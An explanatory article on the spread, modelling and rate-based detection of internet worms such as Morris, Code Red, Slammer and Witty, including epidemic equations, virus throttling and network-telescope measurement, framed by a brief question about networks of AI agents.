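# Rate-based detection and throttling of self-propagating internet worms, and what carries over to networks of AI agents

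## What is an internet worm, and why watch its rate of contact?

An internet worm is a program that spreads copies of itself between machines over a network without human help. Once it is running on one computer, it searches for others with the same weakness, breaks into them and starts a copy on each, and every copy then does the same. In the early 2000s, a few worms infected tens or hundreds of thousands of machines within hours, and in one case within minutes, which is faster than anyone can analyse a program and publish a fix. Researchers responded with defences that watch how many new machines a computer contacts, and how fast, without examining the program's contents. AI agents are language models that act through tools and can read and write messages or files. Whether the same idea would work on instructions that spread among them depends largely on why it worked on worms and where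 it failed.

Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, defines a worm as a program that can run independently and can pass a fully working version of itself to other machines. He defines a virus as code that adds itself to another program and runs only when that program runs. This usually means that a virus waits for a person to open a file or start an application, so Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, expect viruses to spread more slowly. They acknowledge that the line is not sharp, and they list Melissa as a worm even though it spread through emailed Word documents that someone had to open. Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, use the two words interchangeably, and several papers with "virus" in the title are about worms.

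### The Morris worm

Spafford traces the name "worm" to the "tapeworm" programs in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Researchers at Xerox borrowed it for harmless programs that moved between machines doing useful work. The harmful kind became famous on 2 November 1988, when a program written by Robert T. Morris began running on a machine at Cornell University at about 5 p.m. Before midnight it had reached Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and Utah. GAO, which audits for Congress, wrote in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that the program had reportedly infected up to 6,000 computers, on an internet of just over 60,000. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* calls it the first major network-wide attack on computer systems.

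A group at Berkeley had released a partial fix by five the next morning. But the news travelled over the network that the worm was clogging, and some sites had disconnected themselves to keep the worm out. Spafford's chronology records an anonymous posting at 3:34 a.m. with brief instructions for stopping the worm, which took well over 24 hours to spread. Spafford's own warning, sent at 8:18 that morning, reached the University of Maryland at nine in the evening. Any defence that needs people to analyse, write and distribute something is subject to such delays, and the worms that followed were much faster.

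### Addresses, connections and scans

A worm contacts a machine by sending data to its address and to a port on it. DARPA's *Internet Protocol* (1981), which specifies what is now called IPv4, gives each machine a 32-bit address, which allows 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion. The port is a second number that identifies a service on the machine, such as its web server or mail server. A worm that exploits a flaw in one brand of web server therefore sends to the web server's port, and only machines running the flawed software can catch it. The number of machines a worm can infect is its vulnerable population, N.

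Most services use TCP, a protocol that sets up a connection before any data moves. The standard, which Eddy, in *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, revised in 2022, describes a three-way handshake:

1. The first machine sends a short request, a SYN packet.
2. The second machine answers with a SYN-ACK.
3. The first machine acknowledges the answer with an ACK, and data can flow.

Writers on worms call a connection "half-open" between the request and the answer. (In Eddy's standard, the term means an established connection that one side no longer has a record of.) If no machine uses the address, the sender usually gets no answer, so it repeats the request a few times and then gives up.

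UDP, the main alternative, skips all this. *User Datagram Protocol* (Postel, 1980) designed it to send messages with a minimum of mechanism and no guarantee of delivery, so the sender can transmit a packet without waiting for a reply. That suits a very small worm, since the whole program can fit into one packet and the infected machine can move on to the next address without learning whether anything was there. Weaver and colleagues use this to explain why Slammer, a single UDP packet, spread so much faster than Code Red, a TCP worm that spent much of its time waiting for replies. They point out that a TCP worm could avoid this waiting if it were able to build its own raw packets, and could then also scan as fast as its network link allowed.

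A scan is one attempt by an infected machine to reach another address in search of a victim. The simplest method is to pick addresses at random, but almost all of these scans fail. Weaver and colleagues put Code Red's victims at about 360,000 machines, and suggest that this may have been nearly every vulnerable machine that the public internet could reach. With 4.3 billion possible addresses, an infected machine would need nearly 12,000 scans, on average, to find one vulnerable machine. The other scans go to addresses with no machine behind them, to machines without the relevant software, or to machines whose owners have already fixed the flaw.

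This waste makes the worm detectable, because almost nothing else on an ordinary computer makes thousands of attempts to reach unfamiliar machines, most of which fail. But the waste comes from the search method, and a worm can search in other ways. The Morris worm of 1988, the most famous worm of all, mostly read the names of other machines from files on the computers it had entered. This made sense at the time, because only one internet address in 70,000 had a machine. A detector built to notice random scanning might well have missed the Morris worm.

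### Code and behaviour

Antivirus software of the period mostly compared each incoming program with a stock of signatures, which are extracts from the code of known malicious programs, and discarded any program that matched. This method is precise and can protect a machine before the infection starts, but somebody must already have caught a copy of the malicious program. Twycross and Williamson, who worked at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol, point out that skilled people write the signatures and can write only so many in a given time, so the wait for a new signature grows as the number of viruses grows. Some malicious programs also change their code from copy to copy, which defeats the comparison.

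Behavioural detection identifies a worm by what it does. Twycross and Williamson argue that a worm's author can write the spreading code in an enormous number of ways, each needing its own signature, but that a worm that spreads fast can behave in far fewer ways. A fast scanning worm has to send many packets to many different addresses, whatever flaw it exploits and whatever language it is written in. A defence that detects this behaviour doesn't need a sample of the worm, so in principle it works on one that nobody has seen before.

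In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson observed that an infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. An uninfected machine makes connections at a lower rate and tends to return to machines it has used recently. A crude count of connections would flag a computer that opens many connections in a second to a single familiar server. The worm is better distinguished by contact novelty, meaning whether a destination is absent from the sender's recent contacts.

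In an interview with ITBusiness.ca, Williamson said the Nimda worm made around 400 attempts a second to find other machines and Slammer made 800 to 1,000, while normal use contacts roughly one different machine a second. The interview's everyday example of normal use is email, where a computer checks the same mail server repeatedly. Because the rates differ by two or three orders of magnitude, a limit can separate worms from normal use without being set precisely. This is the reasoning behind the virus throttle, which delays connections to new machines and lets connections to recently used ones through.

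The figure for normal machines calls for some caution, because it comes from the laboratory that invented the throttle, and the data in Williamson's first paper were records of web browsing, a fairly tame activity. Williamson conceded in the interview that some protocols and applications are exceptions. Likely examples are a mail server with thousands of correspondents and any program that takes inventory of a network. Behavioural detection will always have this problem, because it infers infection from behaviour that an innocent program might share, whereas a signature match is much stronger evidence of infection.

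Unlike a signature scanner, which protects the machine it runs on, a limit on outgoing contacts protects only other machines, because its own is already infected. Williamson called this approach altruistic and thought it was easier than protecting the machine itself, since an infected machine trying to spread is more conspicuous than a malicious packet arriving.

### Growth and the epidemic threshold

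How much a limit helps depends on how it changes the growth of an outbreak, which can be modeled with ideas from epidemiology. *Push- and Pull-based Epidemic Spreading in Networks* (Xu, Lu and Xu, 2012) credits Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM with starting the study of computer virus dynamics in 1991 by adapting mathematical models of human disease. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995), a later paper from the same group, explains the model. Each infected machine has some chance per day of infecting another, called the birth rate, and some chance per day that its owner notices and cleans it, called the death rate. The virus cannot spread widely if the death rate is higher than the birth rate. If the birth rate is higher, the virus may spread, although it can still die out early by chance.

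Early in an outbreak, the ratio of the birth rate to the death rate is the reproduction number R, the average number of other machines that one infected machine goes on to infect. The epidemic threshold is R = 1. White and colleagues simulated 100 machines above and below this threshold. When the birth rate was five times the death rate, the number of infected machines rose and then levelled off as new infections balanced clean-ups. When the birth rate was 10% below the death rate, the infection spread to a handful of machines and died out.

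A worm's speed is a separate quantity, and the usual measure is the doubling time, the time in which the number of infected machines doubles during early growth. An invented example shows how the two come apart. Take a worm with Code Red's 360,000 potential victims, and let each infected machine scan ten random addresses a second. It will find a new victim about every 20 minutes. If hits came at exactly that interval and nobody cleaned anything, one infected machine would become two after 20 minutes, four after 40, and just over a thousand after 3 hours and 20 minutes. (Real hits come at irregular intervals, which makes the doubling time somewhat shorter.)

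Suppose owners clean and repair each machine an hour after it catches the worm. In that hour it infects about three others, so R is 3 and the outbreak still grows. If every machine is also limited to one scan a second, an infected machine takes more than three hours on average to infect another. Owners clean most machines before they pass the worm on, and R falls to 0.3. A hundred infected machines then infect about 30 more, those infect 9, those about 3, and the outbreak ends at around 140 machines in total.

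If nobody cleans infected machines, the same limit only slows the worm. The doubling time rises from 20 minutes to over three hours, which leaves more time to write a patch, but every infected machine keeps scanning indefinitely and the worm eventually reaches all 360,000 machines. The limit pushes R below 1 only in combination with something that removes infections.

IBM's early data fit the threshold idea reasonably well. White and colleagues had followed several hundred thousand office PCs for six years, and fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses had turned up in a real incident. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses lying below the threshold. Even the successful ones took months or years to become common, because they travelled on diskettes, which people swapped mainly with those around them. A worm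 that scans at random is equally likely to try any address, so the simplest version of the model, in which any machine can infect any other, suits such worms better than it suited the viruses Kephart and White first had in mind. For contact that follows a network of acquaintance, *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* by Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010) extends the threshold to any pattern of links. The threshold then depends on the links only through the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who is connected to whom.

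### Detecting, slowing and stopping

Detecting, slowing and stopping a worm are different goals, though papers on rate-based defence often claim all three together. Detection means judging that a particular machine, or the network as a whole, has a worm, and does not by itself change the spread. Slowing means reducing the number of scans per second, which lengthens the doubling time. It doesn't require detection, because a limiter can apply the same rule to every machine, infected or not. Stopping can mean cutting off a single infected machine, which a limiter can do in moments, or ending the epidemic, which requires R below 1 across the whole population, including machines whose owners never installed any defence.

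Slowing a healthy machine by mistake also does less harm than cutting it off. The slowdown may delay a connection by a second or so, and the user may not notice. Williamson, whose background was in artificial intelligence, was wary of letting software decide to cut a machine off, and gave the example of an antivirus system that turns off the payroll. Williamson preferred to contain the problem automatically and leave the clean-up and the final decisions to a person.

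## How fast did Code Red and Slammer spread, and what equation describes them?

Much of the evidence on how fast a worm spreads when nothing limits it comes from two outbreaks, Code Red in July 2001 and Slammer in January 2003. Code Red took most of a day to finish spreading and Slammer took about ten minutes, but the same short equation fits the early spread of both.

### Code Red, 19 July 2001

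On 18 June 2001 the security firm eEye published a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. A worm that exploited the flaw appeared on 12 July and spread slowly. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown trace this to a mistake in the worm's random number generator. Every copy started the generator from the same seed, so every infected machine tried the same addresses in the same order, and each new infection added almost nothing to the search.

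At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July a second version began to spread, identical except that each copy used a different seed. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, and more than 2,000 a minute at its peak. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) dates the exponential phase to between 11:00 and 16:30 UTC. At midnight the worm stopped spreading, as it was programmed to, and began attacking the White House website.

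Many of the victims were home and small-business machines. The number of active infections rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, which led Moore and colleagues to suspect that the victims included office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server. The worm was stored only in memory, so restarting a machine removed it. But so many other infected machines were scanning by then that some restarted machines were reinfected while their owners were installing the patch.

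### Slammer, 25 January 2003

Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began to spread slightly before 05:30 UTC on a Saturday. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database for which a patch already existed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) during the first minute. Code Red's doubling time was 37 minutes. After about three minutes, Slammer reached its full scanning rate of over 55 million scans a second across the internet. Within ten minutes, it had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines.

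Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses. This is a lower bound, because flaws in Slammer's random number generator prevented many copies from ever reaching the networks the researchers were monitoring.

Slammer had no destructive payload, and the damage came from its traffic. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and trouble with the data-entry terminals of the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the port that Slammer used, which was unusually easy to filter because it carried little important traffic. Blocking it relieved the congestion but didn't limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could.

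### Waiting for replies, or running out of bandwidth

Both worms picked addresses at random, but Slammer was faster mainly because it spread over UDP and did not have to wait for replies. Code Red made up for some of the waiting by running 99 or 100 scanning threads in parallel. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002) report in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* that a thread gave up after 21 seconds. If no address ever answered, 99 threads would therefore make about 4.7 scans a second in total. The real rate must have been somewhat higher, because some addresses answered and freed the thread early.

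Such a worm is latency-limited, meaning that the time it spends waiting for replies limits its speed. A faster internet connection barely speeds it up. More threads would in principle, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* notes that each thread takes memory and processor time, which limits how many an ordinary computer can run.

Slammer fit in a single 404-byte packet and was bandwidth-limited, so an infected machine scanned as fast as its connection could carry packets. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* estimates 280 scans a second for each megabit per second of upload capacity, or 28,000 for a machine with a 100-megabit link. The highest rate observed directly was 26,000 scans a second. The average in the early phase was about 4,000, which corresponds to a link of roughly 14 megabits per second, fast for 2003. Slammer's victims included many well-connected servers.

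### The random-scanning model

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver derived an equation for Code Red's spread within months of the outbreak, in *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines, a the fraction of those machines infected, and s the number of scans each infected machine sends per second.

At any moment aN machines are scanning, and together they send saN scans a second. The number of vulnerable machines still uninfected is N(1 − a), spread over 2^32 addresses, so each scan finds one of them with probability N(1 − a)/2^32. Multiplying the two gives the number of new infections per second, and dividing by N turns this into the growth of the fraction a:

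da/dt = K a(1 − a), where K = sN/2^32

K is the number of new victims that one infected machine finds per unit of time at the start, when nearly every vulnerable machine is still uninfected. The solution is the logistic curve, long familiar from epidemiology:

a(t) = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

T is the time at which the worm has infected half of the vulnerable machines. Changing T moves the curve earlier or later without changing its shape, which depends only on K.

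Moore and colleagues fitted this curve to their counts of infected machines, with N = 360,000, K = 1.6 per hour and T = 16:00 UTC. The S shape is easiest to follow in the numbers that the fit gives:

| Time (UTC) | Infected machines on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | 120 |
| 13:00 | 2,900 |
| 14:00 | 14,000 |
| 15:00 | 60,000 |
| 16:00 | 180,000 |
| 17:00 | 300,000 |
| 18:00 | 346,000 |
| 19:00 | 357,000 |

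Until about 14:00, a is so small that (1 − a) is practically 1, and the growth is exponential. By then, four hours have passed since the outbreak began, but 96% of the eventual victims are still clean, so the outbreak seems minor. Nearly all the time available for a response is in this phase.

The curve is steepest around T, when half of the machines are scanning and half are not yet infected, so the product a(1 − a) peaks at 1/4. New infections then occur at a rate of KN/4, which for Code Red is 2,400 a minute. This agrees well with the observed peak of just over 2,000, especially since the researchers lost their best data source at 16:30. The infected share climbs from 10% to 90% in a time of 4.4/K, or about two and three-quarter hours for Code Red.

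After that, infected machines keep scanning at the same rate, but most of the vulnerable machines they reach already have the worm, so the curve flattens towards 1. Scanning traffic stays at its maximum throughout this last phase, so the outbreak is most visible when few vulnerable machines remain uninfected.

### Fitting Code Red, and a puzzle about 37 minutes

Staniford and colleagues fitted the same equation to different data, the number of scans that reached the Chemical Abstracts Service each hour. They found K = 1.8 per hour and T = 11.9 in US Central time, or about 16:54 UTC. Extending that curve back to 10:00 UTC gives one or two infected machines, which is about right for the start of an outbreak.

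During the exponential phase, the doubling time is ln 2/K, or 0.69/K. Weaver and Staniford's Slammer presentation gives Code Red's scan rate as about 6 per second. With 360,000 vulnerable machines, K is 1.8 per hour and the doubling time is 23 minutes. But the same slide gives a doubling time of about 40 minutes, and the two Slammer reports give 37 minutes.

None of these sources mentions the gap. Most likely, somebody reported 1/K as the doubling time, but 1/K is the time the population takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. For K = 1.6 per hour, 1/K is 37.5 minutes. The Slammer figures have the same pattern. Moore and colleagues estimate that each infected machine initially found 7 victims a minute and equate this with doubling every 8.5 seconds, but at 7 per minute, 1/K is about 8.6 seconds. The printed version of *Inside the Slammer Worm*, headed *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003),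 gives a second estimate of K = 6.7 per minute, fitted to firewall records collected by the DShield project.

| Fit | K | 1/K | True doubling time (0.69/K) | Doubling time in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, Staniford and colleagues | 1.8 per hour | 33 min | 23 min | – |
| Code Red, Moore and colleagues | 1.6 per hour | 37.5 min | 26 min | 37 min |
| Slammer, first estimate | 7 per minute | 8.6 s | 5.9 s | 8.5 s |
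| Slammer, DShield records | 6.7 per minute | 9.0 s | 6.2 s | – |

The fitted curve for Code Red is also inconsistent with a doubling time of 37 minutes. It rises from 120 machines at 11:00 to 180,000 at 16:00, whereas doubling every 37 minutes would have produced only about 33,000. Even so, 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds for Slammer have become the standard doubling times. Anyone who designs a defence around them will overestimate the time available by about 40%.

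The sources offer several possible reasons for the small remaining difference between 23 and 26 minutes. The two fits used different data. The 21-second wait allows as few as 4.7 scans a second, which would lengthen the doubling time to 29 minutes. Machines also dropped out during the day as their owners patched or restarted them.

The figure of 6 scans a second was probably never an independent measurement. *An Information-Theoretical View of Network-Aware Malware Attacks* (2008) gives it more exactly, as 358 scans a minute with N = 360,000, which is the number you get by setting K to 1.8 per hour and solving for s. Moore, Shannon and Brown observed about 11 probes a second, but at that rate the number of infected machines would double every twelve and a half minutes, far too fast for the data. They may have been counting packets, in which case the repeated requests that a machine sends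 to an address that doesn't reply would inflate the number.

Fitting the curve can also give a wrong estimate of the number of vulnerable machines. When Code Red resumed spreading on 1 August, Staniford and colleagues found K = 0.7. The program had not changed, so they inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had dropped to a little under 40% of its July level. But Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of that day, 77% of the July figure. They also tested samples of the original victims and found that only about 32% had been patched before the worm returned. The fit gives only the product of s and N, and the slower growth probably had some cause besides patching.

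### Fitting Slammer

If Slammer's infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds, K was 0.082 per second. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, the equation then implies about 4,700 scans a second from each infected machine. The measured average was about 4,000, which agrees fairly well for an event that was over in minutes. Since 75,000 was only a minimum, the true number of vulnerable machines may have been higher, and at 88,000 the implied rate would match the measured one.

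If 8.5 seconds is really 1/K, the match is worse. The doubling time is then about 6 seconds, and the equation requires 6,700 scans a second, two-thirds more than the measured 4,000. A vulnerable population of around 125,000 would explain the difference. That is possible, given how many copies the researchers could not see, but no count confirms it. The measured average scan rate might equally be too low.

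Infected machines scanned at rates from a few hundred addresses a second on a slow line to 26,000. Staniford and colleagues assumed a single K for every machine, but this variation doesn't by itself invalidate the model. Random scanning finds victims regardless of their connection speed, so early growth depends only on the average scan rate.

Since K is proportional to s, a worm that scans more slowly also spreads more slowly. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) derives from the logistic solution that the time a worm takes to infect any given share of its victims is inversely proportional to its scan rate. If a limiter on every machine had allowed only one scan a second, Code Red infections would have doubled every 2 hours and 20 minutes. Slammer infections would have doubled every 11 hours, because fewer machines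 were vulnerable to it.

### Where the model fails: saturated links

The equation assumes that each infected machine keeps scanning at the same rate no matter how many others are infected. Slammer broke this assumption almost immediately. In Weaver and Staniford's presentation, the worm follows the curve for about the first 40 seconds, and local links fill up in under a minute. In the DShield records, the number of probes follows the fitted curve closely and then abruptly levels off.

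At the peak, 75,000 infected machines sent 55 million scans a second, or about 730 each, less than a fifth of the early average of 4,000. Infected machines at the same site had to share its connection, so each further infection there added little or nothing to the total. Some networks also collapsed under the load, which took their infected machines offline.

Network congestion slowed the last part of Slammer's spread considerably. Without it, the worm would have gone from 10% to 90% of its victims in under a minute. *Coupled Kermack-McKendrick models for randomly scanning and bandwidth-saturating internet worms* adds network capacity to the equation, so that the effective scan rate per machine falls as links fill, and its model accurately reproduces Slammer's total scan rate. However, the congestion came too late to protect many machines. It was also a side effect of Slammer's heavy use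 of bandwidth, and a slightly slower worm would have avoided it.

### Where the model fails: patching and congestion

In the simple model, the number of scanning machines can only rise. On 19 July, however, the number of Code Red scans fell between about 20:00 UTC and midnight. Staniford and colleagues, working from data that ended at 21:00, had concluded that the worm was running out of targets. Zou and colleagues offered another explanation, the two-factor model.

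The first factor is that people cleaned infected machines, patched vulnerable ones before the worm arrived, and blocked traffic or unplugged the network. Zou and colleagues concluded from Moore's data that more than 150,000 of some 350,000 infected machines had stopped scanning before midnight. The second is that the scans disrupted some routers, which slowed the scanning. Routers that normally handle a modest set of addresses received packets for huge numbers of unfamiliar ones, and according to one manufacturer, some ran out of memory and restarted.

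The model sorts machines into four groups: susceptible (S), infectious (I), removed after infection (R) and removed before infection (Q). Here R is a count of machines and has nothing to do with the reproduction number. Four rules govern the changes:

- Infectious machines infect susceptible ones at a rate of β(t)SI.
- Owners clean or disconnect infectious machines at a rate of γI.
- Owners protect susceptible machines at a rate of μS(I + R), so patching speeds up as news of the worm spreads.
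- The infection rate falls as β(t) = β0(1 − I/N)^η, where η sets how strongly congestion bites.

Setting γ, μ and η to zero gives the simple model. With η = 3, the value Zou and colleagues chose, each machine's infection rate drops to about a third of its original value once 30% of the population is infectious.

The number of infectious machines grows only while β(t)S is larger than γ. This is the epidemic threshold again, with β(t)S/γ as the reproduction number. With the chosen values, the reproduction number starts at 16, so cleaning alone was far from enough to stop Code Red. The number of infectious machines stopped growing only when congestion, patching and the shrinking supply of victims had together reduced the reproduction number to 1.

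The resulting curve rises, peaks and declines much as the observed scans did. In the two-factor model, about 60% of susceptible machines are infected by 19:00 UTC, compared with nearly all of them in the simple model. If the lower estimate is right, Code Red's 359,000 victims were well short of the whole vulnerable population, and hundreds of thousands of machines may have escaped because somebody patched them or because the worm stopped spreading at midnight.

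Zou and colleagues also ran 100 simulations of a million machines for each of four cases: neither factor, each one alone, and both together. The version with both matched the data best. Chance had very little effect. Across the 100 runs of that version, the number of infected machines never differed by more than 0.23% of the population.

The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zou and colleagues chose the values of γ, μ, η and β0 to make the curve match. They had no separate measurement of how much congestion slowed the scanning. The decline in scans doesn't show this either, since total traffic falls by half whether half of the machines stop scanning or all of them slow to half speed. Some of the machines that stopped before midnight may also have done so because their clocks were fast. There is good evidence that human intervention mattered, but the share due to congestion is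 closer to a guess.

### Where the model fails: pauses and preferences

The equation also assumes that infected machines scan continuously and choose addresses uniformly at random. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw in August 2001, did neither. It lay dormant for a day after infecting a machine, then sent only one scan in eight to a completely random address and aimed the rest at addresses near its own. Staniford and colleagues found this kind of worm much harder to model because its growth depends on the way vulnerable machines cluster.

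Later work measured pauses in the laboratory. *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022) describes running WannaCry, a worm that struck in 2017, on 51 isolated virtual machines. The experiment varied the number of scanning threads from one to eight and the interval between scans from half a second to 20 seconds, and produced 15 records of the spread. *Cyber Network Resilience against Self-Propagating Malware Attacks* (2022) uses WannaCry traces to argue for adding a group of infected but dormant machines to the model, and finds that a model with this group fits the worm's behaviour more closely than the standard alternatives. A dormant machine sends no scans, so a detector that monitors the rate of contact cannot detect it until it becomes active.

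## How can unused addresses measure a worm?

Much of what researchers know about the spread of Code Red and Slammer comes from packets sent to addresses that no machine was using. A worm that picks addresses at random is as likely to try an unused one as any other, so anyone who controls a large block of unused addresses receives a sample of its scans. A block monitored for such packets is called a network telescope. Routers deliver packets to it as to any other network, and a computer there records them without replying.

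### What arrives at an unused address

Nobody has a good reason to contact an address with no machine behind it. CAIDA, a research centre at the University of California San Diego, runs the largest network telescope available to researchers. *The UCSD Network Telescope* attributes the traffic reaching its unused addresses to scanning, backscatter and mistakes such as mistyped addresses. Backscatter comes from the victims of flooding attacks. An attacker often puts random forged sender addresses on the packets, the victim replies to those addresses, and some replies land in the telescope. Analysts can usually separate backscatter from TCP scans, because a scan begins with a SYN packet and a flooded server typically answers with SYN-ACKs.

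Attackers also send packets with forged sender addresses to the telescope itself. *Through a Smaller Lens* (Degen, Kempen and colleagues, 2026) reports two bursts in one week of April 2025, when the number of sender addresses at the San Diego telescope rose to 79 and 18 times its average. Anyone who counts infected machines by their addresses has to remove such bursts first.

How much a packet reveals depends on the protocol. Slammer's single packet contained the worm itself, but a TCP worm's first packet is only a SYN, so two worms that attack the same port look alike. Some telescopes therefore answer with a SYN-ACK to get the next packet.

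### How long one infected machine goes unnoticed

Network engineers write the size of an address block as a slash and a number. All addresses in a /8 share their first 8 bits, so the block holds 1/2^8, or 1/256, of all IPv4 addresses. In general, a /x block holds a fraction p = 1/2^x of them.

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, worked out what follows for random scanning. Each scan reaches the telescope with probability p, independently of the others, so an infected machine makes 1/p scans on average before one arrives there. At s scans a second, this takes 1/(ps) seconds on average. The probability that at least one scan has arrived after T seconds is

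1 − (1 − p)^(sT)

For a machine that makes 10 scans a second, roughly like one infected with Code Red, the waiting times are:

| Telescope | Addresses | Average wait for the first scan | Wait that covers 95% of machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| /8 | 16.8 million | 25.6 seconds | 1.3 minutes |
| /14 | 262,144 | 27 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| /16 | 65,536 | 1.8 hours | 5.5 hours |
| /24 | 256 | 19.4 days | 58 days |
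| One address | 1 | over 13 years | over 40 years |

The time taken to detect a single machine can differ greatly from the average. A /8 has a 63% chance of recording the machine within the average time of 25.6 seconds, but reaching 99.999% takes nearly five minutes. Detection time falls in proportion as the worm scans faster. But even at Slammer's early average of 4,000 scans a second, a /24 would take an average of 70 minutes to record a given machine, and Slammer finished spreading in ten minutes.

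### From packets to worldwide totals

Dividing the number of scans recorded by p gives an estimate of the number sent worldwide. If a /8 records n scans in a minute, infected machines sent about 256n. The same division gives one machine's scan rate if enough of its packets arrive. A machine making 10 scans a second sends 36,000 in an hour, of which a /8 receives about 141, give or take 12, which is enough to estimate the machine's rate to within about 8%. A /16 receives only one packet every two hours or so, too few to estimate the rate.

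Researchers estimate the number of infected machines by counting the different sender addresses. This count lags behind the actual number because a machine isn't counted until one of its scans reaches the telescope. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 scans a second from each infected one. The count from a /8 telescope was almost identical to the true curve, but the count from a /16 was badly distorted.

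Their formulas also give the size of the error. While infections grow exponentially at a rate K, the telescope has recorded a share ps/(ps + K) of the infected machines. K is about 3 per hour for the simulated worm, so a /8 telescope has recorded 98% of the infected machines and a /16 only 15%.

One correction uses the rate at which new infected machines appear to estimate how many have not yet been recorded. Suppose a /16 has recorded 1,000 infected machines and records 420 new ones in the next hour. If each unrecorded machine had about a 42% chance of appearing in that hour, there were probably about 1,000 unrecorded machines at the start of the hour, for a total of about 2,000. The method assumes that nobody repairs a machine and that scan rates stay constant.

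Total scans are easier to measure because they add up the traffic of every infected machine. In the simulations, a curve fitted to scan counts stayed accurate for address blocks as small as a /24, while fits to machine counts failed for blocks smaller than about a /17. The simulated data were clean, though, and early attempts to fit machine counts from real worms went much worse. Separating the scan rate from the number of vulnerable machines still requires the sender addresses.

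### Where the sample goes wrong

All these calculations assume that the worm picks addresses uniformly at random, but worm authors often got this wrong. Slammer's author made three mistakes in a short address generator: a constant that was off by one, a subtraction in place of an addition, and an OR instruction where an XOR should have cleared a register. As a result, many copies of the worm sent nothing to the researchers' telescope, and scaling up its counts can't account for them.

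A preference for nearby addresses has a more predictable effect. Only one in eight Code Red II scans went to a completely random address, so a /8 telescope worked like a /11 for infected machines elsewhere on the internet. An analyst who multiplied the observed rate by 256 would have estimated an eighth of the true scan rate. Anyone who has read the worm's code can easily correct for this. Moore and colleagues warn that an analyst without the code cannot distinguish a worm that scans part of the address space from a faster one that scans all of it.

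Counting addresses is also an imperfect way to count machines. Many machines in an office or home may share one public address, which makes the count too low. Internet providers also reassign addresses, so one infected machine can appear under several, which makes the count too high. This overcounting grows with time and probably affected Code Red's day-long count far more than Slammer's.

Finally, some packets are lost on the way to the telescope. At Slammer's peak, a /8's share of the traffic would have been about 215,000 packets a second, or nearly 700 megabits a second. A year later, the link into CAIDA's telescope could carry only 100 megabits a second. Losses are worst at the height of an outbreak, so they flatten the peak of the measured curve.

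### Reconstructing the Witty worm

A telescope can recover much more than totals if somebody has disassembled the worm's code. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, used this approach on Witty, a worm that infected more than 12,000 machines in 75 minutes on 20 March 2004. Witty attacked security software made by Internet Security Systems. Each infected machine sent 20,000 copies of the worm and then tried to overwrite part of a randomly chosen disk. If the disk existed, the worm took a new seed for its random number generator from the machine's clock. Then it began sending again.

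The generator multiplied its last number by 214,013, added 2,531,011 and kept the lowest 32 bits. Each packet used four numbers in a row. The top 16 bits of the first two formed the target address, the top 16 bits of the third gave the port, and part of the fourth set the packet's size. An analyst with one packet therefore knows the top half of the first number and can try all 65,536 possibilities for the other half. In practice, only one reproduced the rest of the address and the port. The analyst can then run the generator forwards or backwards to list the packets that the infected machine sent, including those that never reached the telescope.

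When two packets from one machine arrive a few seconds apart, the number of generator steps between them, divided by four, is the number of packets the machine sent in that time. This gives its true sending rate. Kumar and colleagues compared this with the usual estimate, which is the rate of arriving packets multiplied by 256. Even for the best-connected machines, the usual estimate was only about 70% of the true rate, because CAIDA's own link had filled up at about 11,000 packets a second. After correcting for this loss, they put Witty's worldwide rate at around 4 million scans a second.

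They also had data from a second /8 telescope at the University of Wisconsin. After correcting for the saturated links, they compared the two telescopes' estimates for fast machines in 900 internet domains, and these agreed to within 5% for only 29 of them. CAIDA's telescope had a direct research link to many American universities and lost fewer of their packets, while Wisconsin's had better connections to commercial networks. I think this is the most sobering result of the reconstruction, because most figures for worm outbreaks can't be checked against a second telescope.

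Witty built each address by joining halves of two successive numbers from its generator, so it could never produce about 10% of all addresses, and it produced another 10% twice as often as the rest. This flaw made it possible to compare the worm's spread at two scan rates. After 1,000 seconds, the worm had reached half of its eventual victims among the addresses it scanned twice as often, but only about a third among those it scanned at the normal rate.

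Two observations suggest that the attacker started from a list of known targets. Twelve machines were scanning within ten seconds even though Witty could not produce their addresses, and 110 of the 135 infected machines at a US military site appeared in the same ten seconds. Another machine sent valid Witty packets but did not follow the generator's sequence at all, so it was evidently running a different program. Kumar and colleagues identified it as the machine that released the worm.

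The seeds were clock readings, so they also revealed when many of the machines had last started up, and the pattern of reseeding revealed how many disks some of them had. The analysis took a great deal of manual work and depended on the worm's weak random number generator. A worm with a cryptographically strong generator would resist the same analysis.

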